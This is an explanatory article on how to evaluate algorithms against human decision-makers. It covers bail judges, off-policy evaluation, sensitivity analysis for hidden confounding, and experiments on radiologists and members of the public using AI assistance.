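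The simulations assume that the court always follows the algorithm, so the study compares algorithm-alone decisions with human-alone decisions, though the New York judges already received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist. The checklist predicted missed court dates only modestly well and seems to have had limited influence on the judges.

The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, most of which had no such tool. They counted both missed court dates and rearrests as failures. The algorithm would have reduced failures by 18.8% at the judges' release rate, or reduced jailing by 24.5% without increasing failures. This is closer to a true comparison with humans deciding alone, but the data do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction and the estimates depend on filling in the missing outcomes.

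### Judges who already see a risk score

Angelova and colleagues could compare the decisions of judges using an algorithm with those of the algorithm alone, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied already had a risk assessment. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge may override a recommendation because of a different view of how many people to release, or because of a different view of who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers moved the algorithm's cutoff for each judge until it released the same share of defendants as that judge. They then calculated

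Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. A positive Δ means that the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers a different release rate has a Δ of zero.

The judge's own failure rate is recorded, but the algorithm's has to be estimated because judges detained some of the people it would have released. The researchers did this by extrapolating across judges. Suppose a cutoff would release 85% of all defendants. Among the defendants below it, one judge released 80%, of whom 12% failed, and another released 90%, of whom 13% failed. The failure rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone below the cutoff would have a failure rate of about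 14%. This is also the estimate for the algorithm, which would release the same people. If a judge released 85% of all defendants and 16% of those released failed, that judge's Δ is two percentage points.

The actual study fitted such lines to data from 62 judges for each of a range of cutoffs. Unlike contraction, which keeps a lenient judge's detentions, this method estimates what the algorithm would do by itself. But it depends on extending a line to a release rate that few or no judges may have reached.

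The data covered 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (15%) compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The December 2022 draft by Angelova and colleagues has the same three figures. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and its abstract still gives the 90% and 10%.

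The 90% is an estimate of the share of judges whose true performance was worse, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. The researchers used a statistical model instead of counting judges with a positive Δ because, with an average of about 600 cases each, some judges would look good or bad by luck. They caution that the data are generally too noisy to measure any one judge reliably. Still, the differences between judges were not all luck, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

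Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those more likely to beat the algorithm and the rest, to see what the better judges did differently. The better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's on average, and the other group's was 3.5 points above it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way.

The better and weaker judges also differed in how they used other information. As in New York, the researchers built models of the judges' usual decisions. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they noticed useful things the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges did worse than theirs and were more easily swayed by unrelated events. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release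 rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

A court that abolished overrides would therefore lose the useful ones made by its best judges, even if its decisions improved on average. The result may also be specific to this city's procedure. Judges there generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and listen to lawyers may learn more useful information.

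The study also does not show that the risk score made these judges worse, because every decision came with a score. They might have made even more mistakes without one. The New York results can't answer this question, because the judges, defendants and algorithm were all different. Answering it requires comparing decisions made with and without the score in the same court, as the Dane County trial does.

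### How well the assumptions hold

Both studies need lenient and strict judges to receive similar cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 60 judges worked in rotation, and the researchers compared judges who worked similar shifts. Within those shifts, recorded characteristics did not predict which judge a defendant got. This check can't cover unrecorded characteristics, but working in rotation gives judges little opportunity to choose their cases.

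Contraction can also overstate an algorithm's performance if lenient judges are unusually perceptive. Suppose they detain few people but choose them very well, by noticing warning signs that are missing from the file. The people they release would then be safer than their files suggest, and some of the algorithm's apparent success would be due to the judges. The lenient judges and the algorithm together would still have done better than the strict judges, but a court couldn't expect the same result from the algorithm alone.

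Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training an algorithm only on people released by the most lenient group of judges. If those judges had been especially good at detaining dangerous people, the algorithm would have underestimated failures among people released by stricter judges. But its predictions were close to the actual rates for all four stricter groups.

Skilled lenient judges could also bias the extrapolation. The low failure rates among people they release would pull down the lenient end of the line, making the estimate for releasing everyone too low and the algorithm look too good. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would fail if the court released everyone, whereas 15.9% of the people judges released did fail. If these figures are right, the judges were detaining people who were slightly safer than average. Angelova and colleagues also estimated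 that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison with the algorithm. The standard error is 1 percentage point for the 14.7% and 14.1 points for the 69%, so the true share could plausibly be below half. The uncertainty also affects the main result, because the algorithm was not much better than random release either. At a release rate of just over 80%, its estimated failure rate was 13.8%, less than one point below the random rate. Much of the judges' 2.4-point disadvantage therefore depends on the estimated risk of the whole group of defendants.

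To check how much extending the line mattered, the researchers stopped it at the most lenient judge's release rate for each cutoff and allowed the remaining defendants to be as risky or as safe as possible. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This check is informative because some judges released nearly everyone, and at the lower cutoffs there was generally a judge who released everyone below the cutoff. Without using the differences between judges, best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

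In some courts, judges differ too little for either method to work. In New York, even the most lenient group of judges released only 82.9% of defendants, so contraction could not evaluate an algorithm that would release 90%. The problem is harder if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, because then no judge's records contain the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in outcomes for such cases from the experts' shared decision, if there is reason to think their expertise explains the agreement. This may help train an algorithm, but using those outcomes to compare the algorithm with the experts would mean assuming that the experts were right.

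### Did the judges have other aims?

A judge who looks bad at preventing missed court dates may be trying to prevent violence, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes. At the judges' release rate, the algorithm trained on missed court dates would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%, rearrests for violent crime by 15%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes would have reduced rearrests for them by 57.3%, while still doing better than the judges on missed court dates.

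Judges might also have accepted more failures because they wanted to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants. The algorithm would have raised these defendants' combined share of the jail population from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers prevented it from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. Judges might also have released risky people because the jails were full, so the researchers made the algorithm match the city's release rate in each three-month period, and it still had an advantage.

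The New York data don't include defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues could not test directly whether judges were making allowances for them. They turned to an experiment in Philadelphia in the early 1980s that gave bail guidelines based on predicted risk to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random. Those judges' decisions agreed with the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. But as Albright's work on lenient recommendations suggests, judges may also follow advice because it protects them from blame, so the experiment does not rule out that judges had other aims.

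The legal standard is clearer in Angelova and colleagues' study, because judges in that city could consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but the results were similar when the researchers looked only at missed court dates, only at new arrests or only at new arrests for violent offenses. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities in release among people with the same misconduct potential, so the less accurate judges do not seem to have been giving up accuracy for fairness.

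To check whether judges were pursuing aims that the law does not allow, the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards one of those groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this comparison cannot detect sympathy for, say, a defendant with small children. Also, most of the recorded misconduct consisted of new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes.

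## Estimating a proposed policy when people saw more than the records show

Comparing lenient judges with strict ones requires a court that has both and gives them similar cases. Many organisations lack such variation or don't record who made each decision. They can still use off-policy evaluation, which uses records produced under one decision rule to estimate how a proposed rule would perform. Its basic methods assume that nothing missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome, so researchers have also worked out how wrong the estimate could be if that assumption is false.

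Suppose judges decided 1,000 cases without an algorithm, and an analyst then ran an algorithm on the same files.

| | Judges released | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm would release** | 600, of whom 100 reoffended | 150, outcomes unknown |
| **Algorithm would detain** | 100, of whom 50 reoffended | 150, outcomes unknown |

The two kinds of error count equally here (l = 1), so classification risk is the share of decisions that are wrong.

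### Weighting, modelling and combining the two

Inverse propensity weighting lets each released person stand in for detained people with similar files. The propensity, e(x), is here the probability that judges release someone with file x. The estimated risk of the algorithm is

R = (1/n) × sum over released people of [loss ÷ e(x)]

where n is the number of cases and the loss is 1 if the algorithm's decision would have been wrong and 0 if it would have been right.

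For simplicity, suppose files differ only in what the algorithm would recommend. The judges released 600 of the 750 people the algorithm would release, so e(x) is 0.8 and each of the 600 counts as 1.25 people. Of those 600, 100 reoffended, and they represent 125 mistaken releases. The judges released 100 of the 250 people the algorithm would detain, so each of the 100 counts as 2.5 people. Of those 100, 50 did not reoffend, and they represent 125 unnecessary detentions. The algorithm's estimated risk is 250 out of 1,000, or 0.25.

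Outcome modelling predicts the missing outcomes instead. The analyst calculates how often released people with each kind of file reoffended and applies that rate to everyone with the same kind of file. This gives 125 mistaken releases (one-sixth of 750) and 125 unnecessary detentions (half of 250), so the estimate is again 0.25.

The two methods agree here because there are only two kinds of file. With dozens of variables, the analyst needs statistical models of both releases and outcomes. A poor outcome model biases the predictions, while weighted estimates become unstable when releases are rare, because a released person with a propensity of 0.02 counts as 50 people.

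The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

R = (1/n) × sum over everyone of [q(x) + (S ÷ e(x)) × (loss − q(x))]

Here q(x) is the predicted loss, and S is 1 for people the judges released and 0 for people they detained. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that 10% of the 750 would reoffend, or 75 people. It predicts 60 reoffenders among the 600 released people, but 100 reoffended. Weighting the missing 40 by 1.25 adds 50, which brings the total to the correct 125. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right but the analyst uses a propensity of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Weighting alone would give 167 mistaken releases. The doubly robust estimate is still 125, because the wrong weights multiply a prediction error of zero.

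The estimate is sound in large samples if either model is right. For this reason, *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) calls it a natural default. If both models are slightly off, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, so errors of 10% in each leave an error of about 1%.

All three methods depend on two conditions. The first, overlap, is that judges sometimes release people with every kind of file. If they had detained all 250 people the algorithm would detain, there would be no released people to represent them. The second, no unobserved confounding, is that among people with the same file, the judges' choice is unrelated to Y(0), whether the person would reoffend if released. Analysts can check the records for poor overlap, but they can't check for unobserved confounding this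 way because it concerns the missing outcomes.

### When the naive estimate picks the worse policy

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives a small example in which every case has the same file. Half the cases have an unrecorded feature that the human decision-maker tends to notice. The outcome is a harm score, so lower is better.

| | Score if treated | Score if not treated | Share the human treats |
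|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden feature present** | −2 | 0 | 80% |
| **Hidden feature absent** | 0 | −1 | 20% |

The human usually makes the better choice and averages −1.2, where lower is better. An algorithm has only the files, which are all identical, so it has to treat everyone or no one. Treating everyone would average −1.0, which is worse than the human's average.

An analyst using the records would conclude the opposite. The hidden feature is present in 80% of the cases the human chose to treat, and the average score of those cases is −1.6. Because the files are identical, weighting and outcome modelling both take −1.6 as the score for treating everyone. The algorithm appears to beat the human by 0.4 because the human chose well which cases to treat, but it is really worse by 0.2. More data would not help, and neither would the doubly robust estimator, since both of its models would be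 wrong because they are missing the same feature.

The bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a case. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider patients with sepsis, whom doctors treat in a series of steps. Weighting then multiplies one ratio for each step. If hidden information makes each of ten ratios wrong by a factor of 1.2, their product can be wrong by a factor of about 6.

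Namkoong and colleagues get useful limits on the error by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. In sepsis, this might be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when the hospital often has no record of the patient's other illnesses. They assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. That assumption would be harder to defend if doctors kept adjusting treatment according to how the patient looked.

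### Leaving out the cases where both agree

An analyst who doesn't trust the judges' files can start by assuming nothing about the 300 detained people. This approach, called partial identification, gives a range of possible answers instead of one.

The judges made 150 known errors, all of them releases that led to a new crime. Anywhere from none to all of their 300 detentions may also have been unnecessary, so their risk is between 0.15 and 0.45. The algorithm would also make 150 known errors: 100 mistaken releases and 50 unnecessary detentions. It could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of the 300 people whose outcomes are unknown, so its risk is also between 0.15 and 0.45. Subtracting the judges' range from the algorithm's gives a difference in risk between −0.30 and +0.30.

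That range is wider than necessary. To get −0.30, the analyst has to assume that all 150 people whom both would detain would reoffend if released when calculating the algorithm's risk, and that none of them would when calculating the judges' risk. Guerdan and colleagues avoid this contradiction by bounding the difference in risk directly. The judges and the algorithm are either both right or both wrong about anyone they treat the same way, so those cases cancel out of the difference.

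That leaves 250 disagreements. Among the 100 people only the judges released, the algorithm would correct 50 errors and make 50 new ones, for no net change. Among the 150 people only the judges detained, the algorithm would be wrong about those who would reoffend and the judges were wrong about the rest. If a of the 150 would reoffend, the difference in risk is

[a − (150 − a)] ÷ 1,000 = (2a − 150) ÷ 1,000

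which lies between −0.15 and +0.15. The new range is half as wide as the old one, although the analyst has assumed nothing more about the missing outcomes.

Cancelling doesn't help if the court compares reoffending rates among released people. The judges' rate is 150 out of 700 and the algorithm's is (100 + a) out of 750, and neither rate depends on the 150 people whom both would detain. The method helps most with measures that count unnecessary detentions, in places where judges and the algorithm would both detain many people.

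### How dangerous the detained people would have to be

Even the narrower range includes zero, so the analyst needs an assumption about the 150 people. If they would reoffend at the same 1-in-6 rate as the 600 released people with similar files, a is 25 and the difference is −0.10, in the algorithm's favour. Weighting and outcome modelling both make this assumption, while a sensitivity analysis relaxes it gradually.

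| Reoffending rate of the 150, relative to the 600 | Would-be reoffenders among the 150 | Algorithm's risk minus judges' risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 25 | −0.10 |
| Between half and twice | 12.5 to 50 | −0.125 to −0.05 |
| Between a third and three times | 8.3 to 75 | −0.133 to 0 |
| Between a quarter and four times | 6.3 to 100 | −0.138 to +0.05 |

The sign changes once the rate exceeds three times 1 in 6, or 50%. People whom the judges released and the algorithm would have detained also reoffended 50% of the time. For the judges to do better than the algorithm, the detained people it considered safe would therefore have to be more dangerous than the released people it considered dangerous. This could happen if judges regularly heard about threats or drug problems that were not in the file, but they would need a lot of such information.

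The difference in risk is [(a − 50) + l(a − 100)] ÷ 1,000, so the tipping point depends on l. But however the court weighs the two errors, the algorithm has the lower risk if fewer than 50 of the 150 would reoffend, and the judges have the lower risk if more than 100 would.

The marginal sensitivity model, from a 2006 paper by Tan, assumes a limit on how much hidden information influenced the judges' decisions, rather than on the reoffending rate. It compares the odds that judges detain someone with a given file to the odds that they detain someone with the same file and a particular hidden characteristic. The ratio of these odds is assumed to lie between 1/Λ and Λ. When Λ is 1, hidden information made no difference to the decisions.

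The judges detained 150 and released 600 of the people the algorithm would release, so the odds of detention in that group are 0.25. If 75 of those they detained would reoffend, the odds for would-be reoffenders are 75 to 100, or 0.75. That is three times as high, so Λ has to be at least 3. By Bayes' rule, this ratio always equals the reoffending rate among the detained divided by the rate among the released. In that case, the judges detained 43% of would-be reoffenders and only 13% of everyone else, among people the algorithm could not tell apart.

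Rosenbaum's older model directly compares the odds of detention for two people with the same file. Those odds are 0.75 for would-be reoffenders and 75 to 500, or 0.15, for the others, so the ratio is 5. The same amount of hidden information is therefore 3 under the marginal model and 5 under Rosenbaum's. A finding that "holds up to 3" tolerates less hidden information under Rosenbaum's model than under the marginal one.

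Gao and Yin apply the marginal model to their example with a limit of 4, just enough to cover what the human actually did. Under that limit, treating everyone could score as badly as −1.0. The human's score of −1.2 is better, so their method leaves the cases with the human. This rule is cautious and doesn't establish who is better, because the range for treating everyone also includes scores better than −1.2.

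A range can be narrow simply because the analyst chose a small Λ, and the analyst cannot tell from the records which value is right. This limits the advice in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to trust an estimate if the range is narrow and collect more data if it is wide. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues with Λ set to 1.4, the range stopped covering the true difference when the real confounding was stronger. Reporting the value of Λ at which the conclusion changes, such as 3 in the example above, is more informative. Cancelling agreements raises that value. In another simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, a difference in the true positive rate held up to a Λ of 2.3 with cancelling and only 1.4 without it.

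### Getting the limits from other data

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, bring these approaches together. For each kind of file, they define δ(x) as the reoffending rate of detained people minus the rate of released people. The overall rate is then

rate among released people + share detained × δ(x)

The analyst chooses upper and lower limits for δ(x). Setting both to zero assumes that no confounding affects this rate, while allowing every possible value assumes nothing about confounding. Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn these limits into ranges for an algorithm's error rates, using doubly robust corrections where possible.

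One option is the multiplier in the table above. Rambachan and colleagues prefer it to limits on the decisions, which they think are hard to reason about when people made the decisions. A bail official may have some idea whether detained people are twice as dangerous as released people with similar files, but few would have an opinion about an odds ratio for detention.

Another option is to use a proxy, a related outcome that the records contain for everyone. A lender may know, for example, whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card. Suppose card and loan outcomes match for 90% of accepted applicants, and the lender assumes the same rate for rejected applicants. If 5% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card, between 5% and 15% would have defaulted on the loan. This range would be wrong if the true match rate were lower for rejected applicants.

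Differences between decision-makers can also provide limits. Here the decision-maker is an instrument, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Contraction uses the same kind of differences. Suppose the court randomly assigned the 1,000 cases to two judges, and each saw 375 of the 750 people the algorithm would release.

| | Released | Reoffended after release | Detained | Would-be reoffenders among the 375 |
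|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient judge** | 350 | 60 | 25 | 60 to 85 |
| **Strict judge** | 250 | 40 | 125 | 40 to 165 |

Because the two groups are alike apart from chance, both ranges must hold for each group. The lenient judge's range is tighter and implies 120 to 170 would-be reoffenders among all 750 people. The records show 100 of them, so the other 20 to 70 are among the 150 detained people. The algorithm's risk minus the judges' risk is therefore between −0.11 and −0.01. Because of random assignment, we can conclude that the algorithm's risk is lower without assuming anything about what the judges saw.

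*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reports a simulation in which hidden information grew more important. Rules based on outcome modelling became much less reliable, while limits from an instrument stayed valid but widened. Guerdan and colleagues found that their ranges also stayed valid when the instrument had little effect on decisions, though they became less useful. The ranges were no longer valid when the instrument affected the outcome directly, which might happen in a court if strict judges also ordered closer supervision for the people they released.

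Rambachan and colleagues tested the multiplier on 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The records omit some reasons why the other applications did not lead to loans, such as a better offer from a competitor. The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans. If unfunded applicants would have defaulted as often as funded ones with the same records, the score's mean squared error was 0.143. If they could have been up to twice as likely to default, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182.

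Some conclusions can hold despite this uncertainty. The score's error was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. To rule out a real gap in accuracy, the bank would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same files. Someone who knows the loan market can dispute that figure, so it is much more useful than a general warning about hidden factors. However, the study evaluated only the score and did not compare it with the bank's past decisions.

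### Automatic enrolment in a care programme

Guerdan and colleagues used their synthetic records of the extra-care programme to compare the choices of doctors who saw a risk score with automatic enrolment by predicted cost. They had no record of which doctor made each decision, so they could not use an instrument and relied on the marginal sensitivity model instead, with Λ set to 1.2.

Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of the roughly 48,000 patients. Outcomes were missing for the other 99%, so the range would have been uninformative without strong assumptions. Adding more patients would not have helped unless doctors had enrolled a larger share of them. So the researchers kept all 452 enrolled patients and a random 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrolment rate in the sample to 18%. They used 40% of these records to build the cost model and 60% to compare the policies. The automatic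 rule enrolled patients whose predicted costs were above the 55th percentile.

The first measure was negative predictive value, the share of patients left out of the programme who were rightly excluded. With cancelling, the automatic rule did worse than the doctors in every group except White patients under 65, where the range for the difference included zero. Bounding each policy separately gave a clear result only for patients aged 65 and over. The automatic rule also had a higher expected loss when missing a sick patient was counted as ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

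These results weakly favour keeping the doctors involved. A Λ of 1.2 assumes that hidden information changes the odds of enrolment by at most about 20%, which seems low for doctors who meet their patients. Dropping about 96% of the unenrolled patients also removed most of the missing outcomes, so the ranges are narrower than the full records would justify. Guerdan and colleagues say that their analysis is too narrow, and synthetic data too limited, to judge the real programme.

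### Estimates that fail with nothing hidden

Off-policy estimates can be badly wrong even without unobserved confounders. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested six estimators on rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Li simulated the past decisions, so the true propensities were available and there were no unobserved confounders.

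Weighting did worst when the old policy seldom made the choices the new one would make. With the most selective old policies, weighting's estimates were off by more than 10% in 8% of settings when the old policy used the same score as the new rule, and in 32% when it used an unrelated score. This is a problem for anyone replacing human judgement with an algorithm, because the records are least informative where the algorithm would change decisions the most.

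Analysts can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 people have a weight of 1 and one person has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 150² ÷ 2,600, or about 9. The 101 records provide about as much information as nine equally weighted ones because one person has a third of the total weight.

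No court knows its judges' true propensities, so analysts must estimate them. When Li did this, the share of settings in which weighting was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model. These are hard cases because the artificial policies were difficult to reconstruct. The doubly robust estimator's results barely changed. With the crudest model, which gave everyone the same propensity, the effective sample size became misleading, and the estimates that looked safest by that measure tended to be the worst.

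Li also found that rules look better than they are when analysts test them on the same records used to develop them. Using separate records reduced this bias by 58–92%, but the resulting estimate reflects the performance of the method for developing rules more than that of any one rule.

The doubly robust estimator is the best default on this evidence, but it did well in a test where the records contained everything the decision-makers saw. In Gao and Yin's example, it would still rank the worse policy higher. An analyst evaluating human decisions therefore needs a sensitivity analysis as well.

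### How people would respond to the recommendations

A court that plans to show the algorithm's recommendations to its judges needs to know more than how the judges and the algorithm each perform alone. Suppose someone could fill in every missing outcome in the 1,000 cases, and that 25 of the 150 people whom only the judges detained would reoffend, along with 75 of the 150 whom both would detain. The completed records would fully determine how each performs alone, with a risk of 0.35 for the judges and 0.25 for the algorithm.

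The algorithm disagrees with the judges in 250 cases and is right in 175 of them. If judges saw the recommendations, their risk would fall to 0.175 if they changed only those 175 decisions, or rise to 0.425 if they changed only the other 75. The complete records are compatible with both results because they contain only decisions judges made without seeing the recommendations.

To get an estimate, the analyst has to assume how often judges would follow the algorithm when they would otherwise have disagreed. Let p be the share of right recommendations they follow in those cases and w the share of wrong ones. If they leave all their other decisions unchanged, the human-with-algorithm risk is

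0.350 − 0.175p + 0.075w

| Right recommendations followed (p) | Wrong recommendations followed (w) | Human-with-algorithm risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0.223 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.300 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.360 |

Judges with the algorithm do better than either alone in the first row and worse than either alone in the last. An analyst who assumes that judges follow recommendations at random, so that p equals w, will always get a risk between 0.25 and 0.35. The assumption itself rules out any benefit from good overrides.

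*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) bounds the effect of introducing a model when a person decides whether to follow it. It relies on data from a randomised trial and on explicit assumptions about how people will act, including that their trust depends on how well the model seems to perform. If trust does depend on this, p and w may change when the algorithm changes, and again as people gain experience with it. Alves and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with software that keeps learning after deployment. Because off-policy evaluation assesses a fixed rule, they use it to screen candidates, not to guarantee their performance.

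Past human-alone decisions are more useful for evaluating a division of labour. Gao and Yin's system sends each case either to a person or to an algorithm, and the person never sees a recommendation. The records therefore contain evidence about both kinds of decision, subject to all the problems of missing outcomes. The analyst still has to assume that people will decide their share of the cases as they did before, but a judge who now receives only the difficult cases may decide them differently.

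## Testing people with the algorithm on cases whose answers are known

Before an algorithm is deployed, researchers can measure how often people follow its right and wrong recommendations. They gather cases whose answers they already know, such as old scans or written descriptions of patients, and ask people to decide them with and without the algorithm. They also run the algorithm alone on the same cases. They can then score people alone, the algorithm alone, and people using the algorithm on every case, because no outcomes are missing as a result of a judge's or doctor's earlier decision.

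### Designing the test

Researchers can give the algorithm to half of the participants, or have everyone work both with and without it. Separate groups are simpler, but people differ a lot in skill. Suppose radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and the algorithm adds 2 points. With 50 radiologists in each group, chance differences in skill between the groups give the measured improvement a standard error of 1.6 points, so the study could easily miss the algorithm's effect. If every radiologist works both ways, differences in skill cancel out.

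Differences in difficulty also cancel out if people read the same cases twice, with and without the algorithm, but they may remember the cases the second time. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers assessed every X-ray alone and then again with AI after a month's gap, called a washout, which gave them time to forget. But the AI session always came second, so any benefit of practice would look like a benefit of the AI. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice, and the reading with AI was equally likely to come first or second. This order keeps practice from favoring the AI, but without a set washout, someone who saw the AI's answer first might remember it when reading alone.

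Someone also has to decide the right answer for each case, and sometimes a medical test can settle it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* used 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer and half from patients whose CT scans showed no nodule or mass. These answers are firm, but the researchers got them by leaving out unclear cases, including cancer patients whose X-rays showed certain other abnormalities, so such a test may be easier than ordinary work.

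If no such test exists, researchers often ask a panel of experts to label the cases. A panel can label every case, which avoids the selective labels problem, but the scores then measure agreement with the panel. Its members shouldn't also be participants, and they shouldn't see the algorithm's answers, because that could make them more likely to agree with it.

The results also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose an algorithm helps readers catch 90% of cancers instead of 80%, but they clear only 92% of healthy patients instead of 95%. With 90 X-rays, half of them showing cancer, the number of correct readings rises from about 79 to 82. With 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have cancer, it falls from about 949 to 920, because readers catch one more cancer but raise about 30 more false alarms. Researchers can reweight their results to match the real mix, but this assumes that people read each kind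 of case the same way whatever the mix. Someone who has just seen cancer in half the X-rays may be quicker to suspect it in the next one.

People and algorithms often work from different information. Giving both the same file tests which of them uses it better, but a court or hospital usually needs to know how well people decide with the algorithm when they also have everything they would normally see.

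### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probability of various chest conditions from an X-ray alone. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they saw it alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both.

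The researchers used three designs because each has a different weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The washout seems to have worked. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

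Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital set the reference answers, using both the X-ray and the patient's history. The table shows the average gap between the probability a participant gave and the reference answer (1 if the condition was present, 0 if it was absent) for the two main groups of conditions in the study.

| What the radiologist saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
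| X-ray and AI | 0.229 |
| X-ray and clinical history | 0.217 |
| X-ray, clinical history and AI | 0.221 |

The history reduced errors by about 4%. The AI made no detectable difference, although its AUROC of 0.85 on its own was better than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. They did not combine that information with the AI's estimates as well as the formula did.

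The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose judgments count as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the expert panel's answers with the average view of the other participants who had seen the patient's history, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists. The choice of answers had less influence on the main result. Under six alternative ways of scoring, the AI's effect on average error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019, so none showed a large benefit.

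Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI, so that a hospital could give it only to them. In data on 140 of the participants, years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict who improved. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either, though they can appear to if the same unaided readings are used to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who has bad luck on those readings will look weak, and will then seem to improve with the AI because the bad luck is unlikely to recur. The apparent pattern largely disappeared when Yu and colleagues used one set of patients to measure unaided skill and a different set to measure improvement.

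### The public with a chatbot

A chatbot depends on what its user types, whereas the AI in the radiology experiment received each X-ray directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read descriptions of patients and imagined that the symptoms were their own. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice.

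Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. The study used separate groups, with 600 responses in each, because someone who has worked through a scenario can't start afresh. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

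| | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model alone: right course of action | Relevant conditions named per response by participants (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 94.7% | 64.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| **Llama 3** | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.39–0.50 |
| **Command R+** | 90.8% | 55.5% | 0.34–0.43 |
| **Control group** | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Whichever model participants used, fewer than 34.5% of their responses included a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time overall, and those with a chatbot did no better or worse than the control group.

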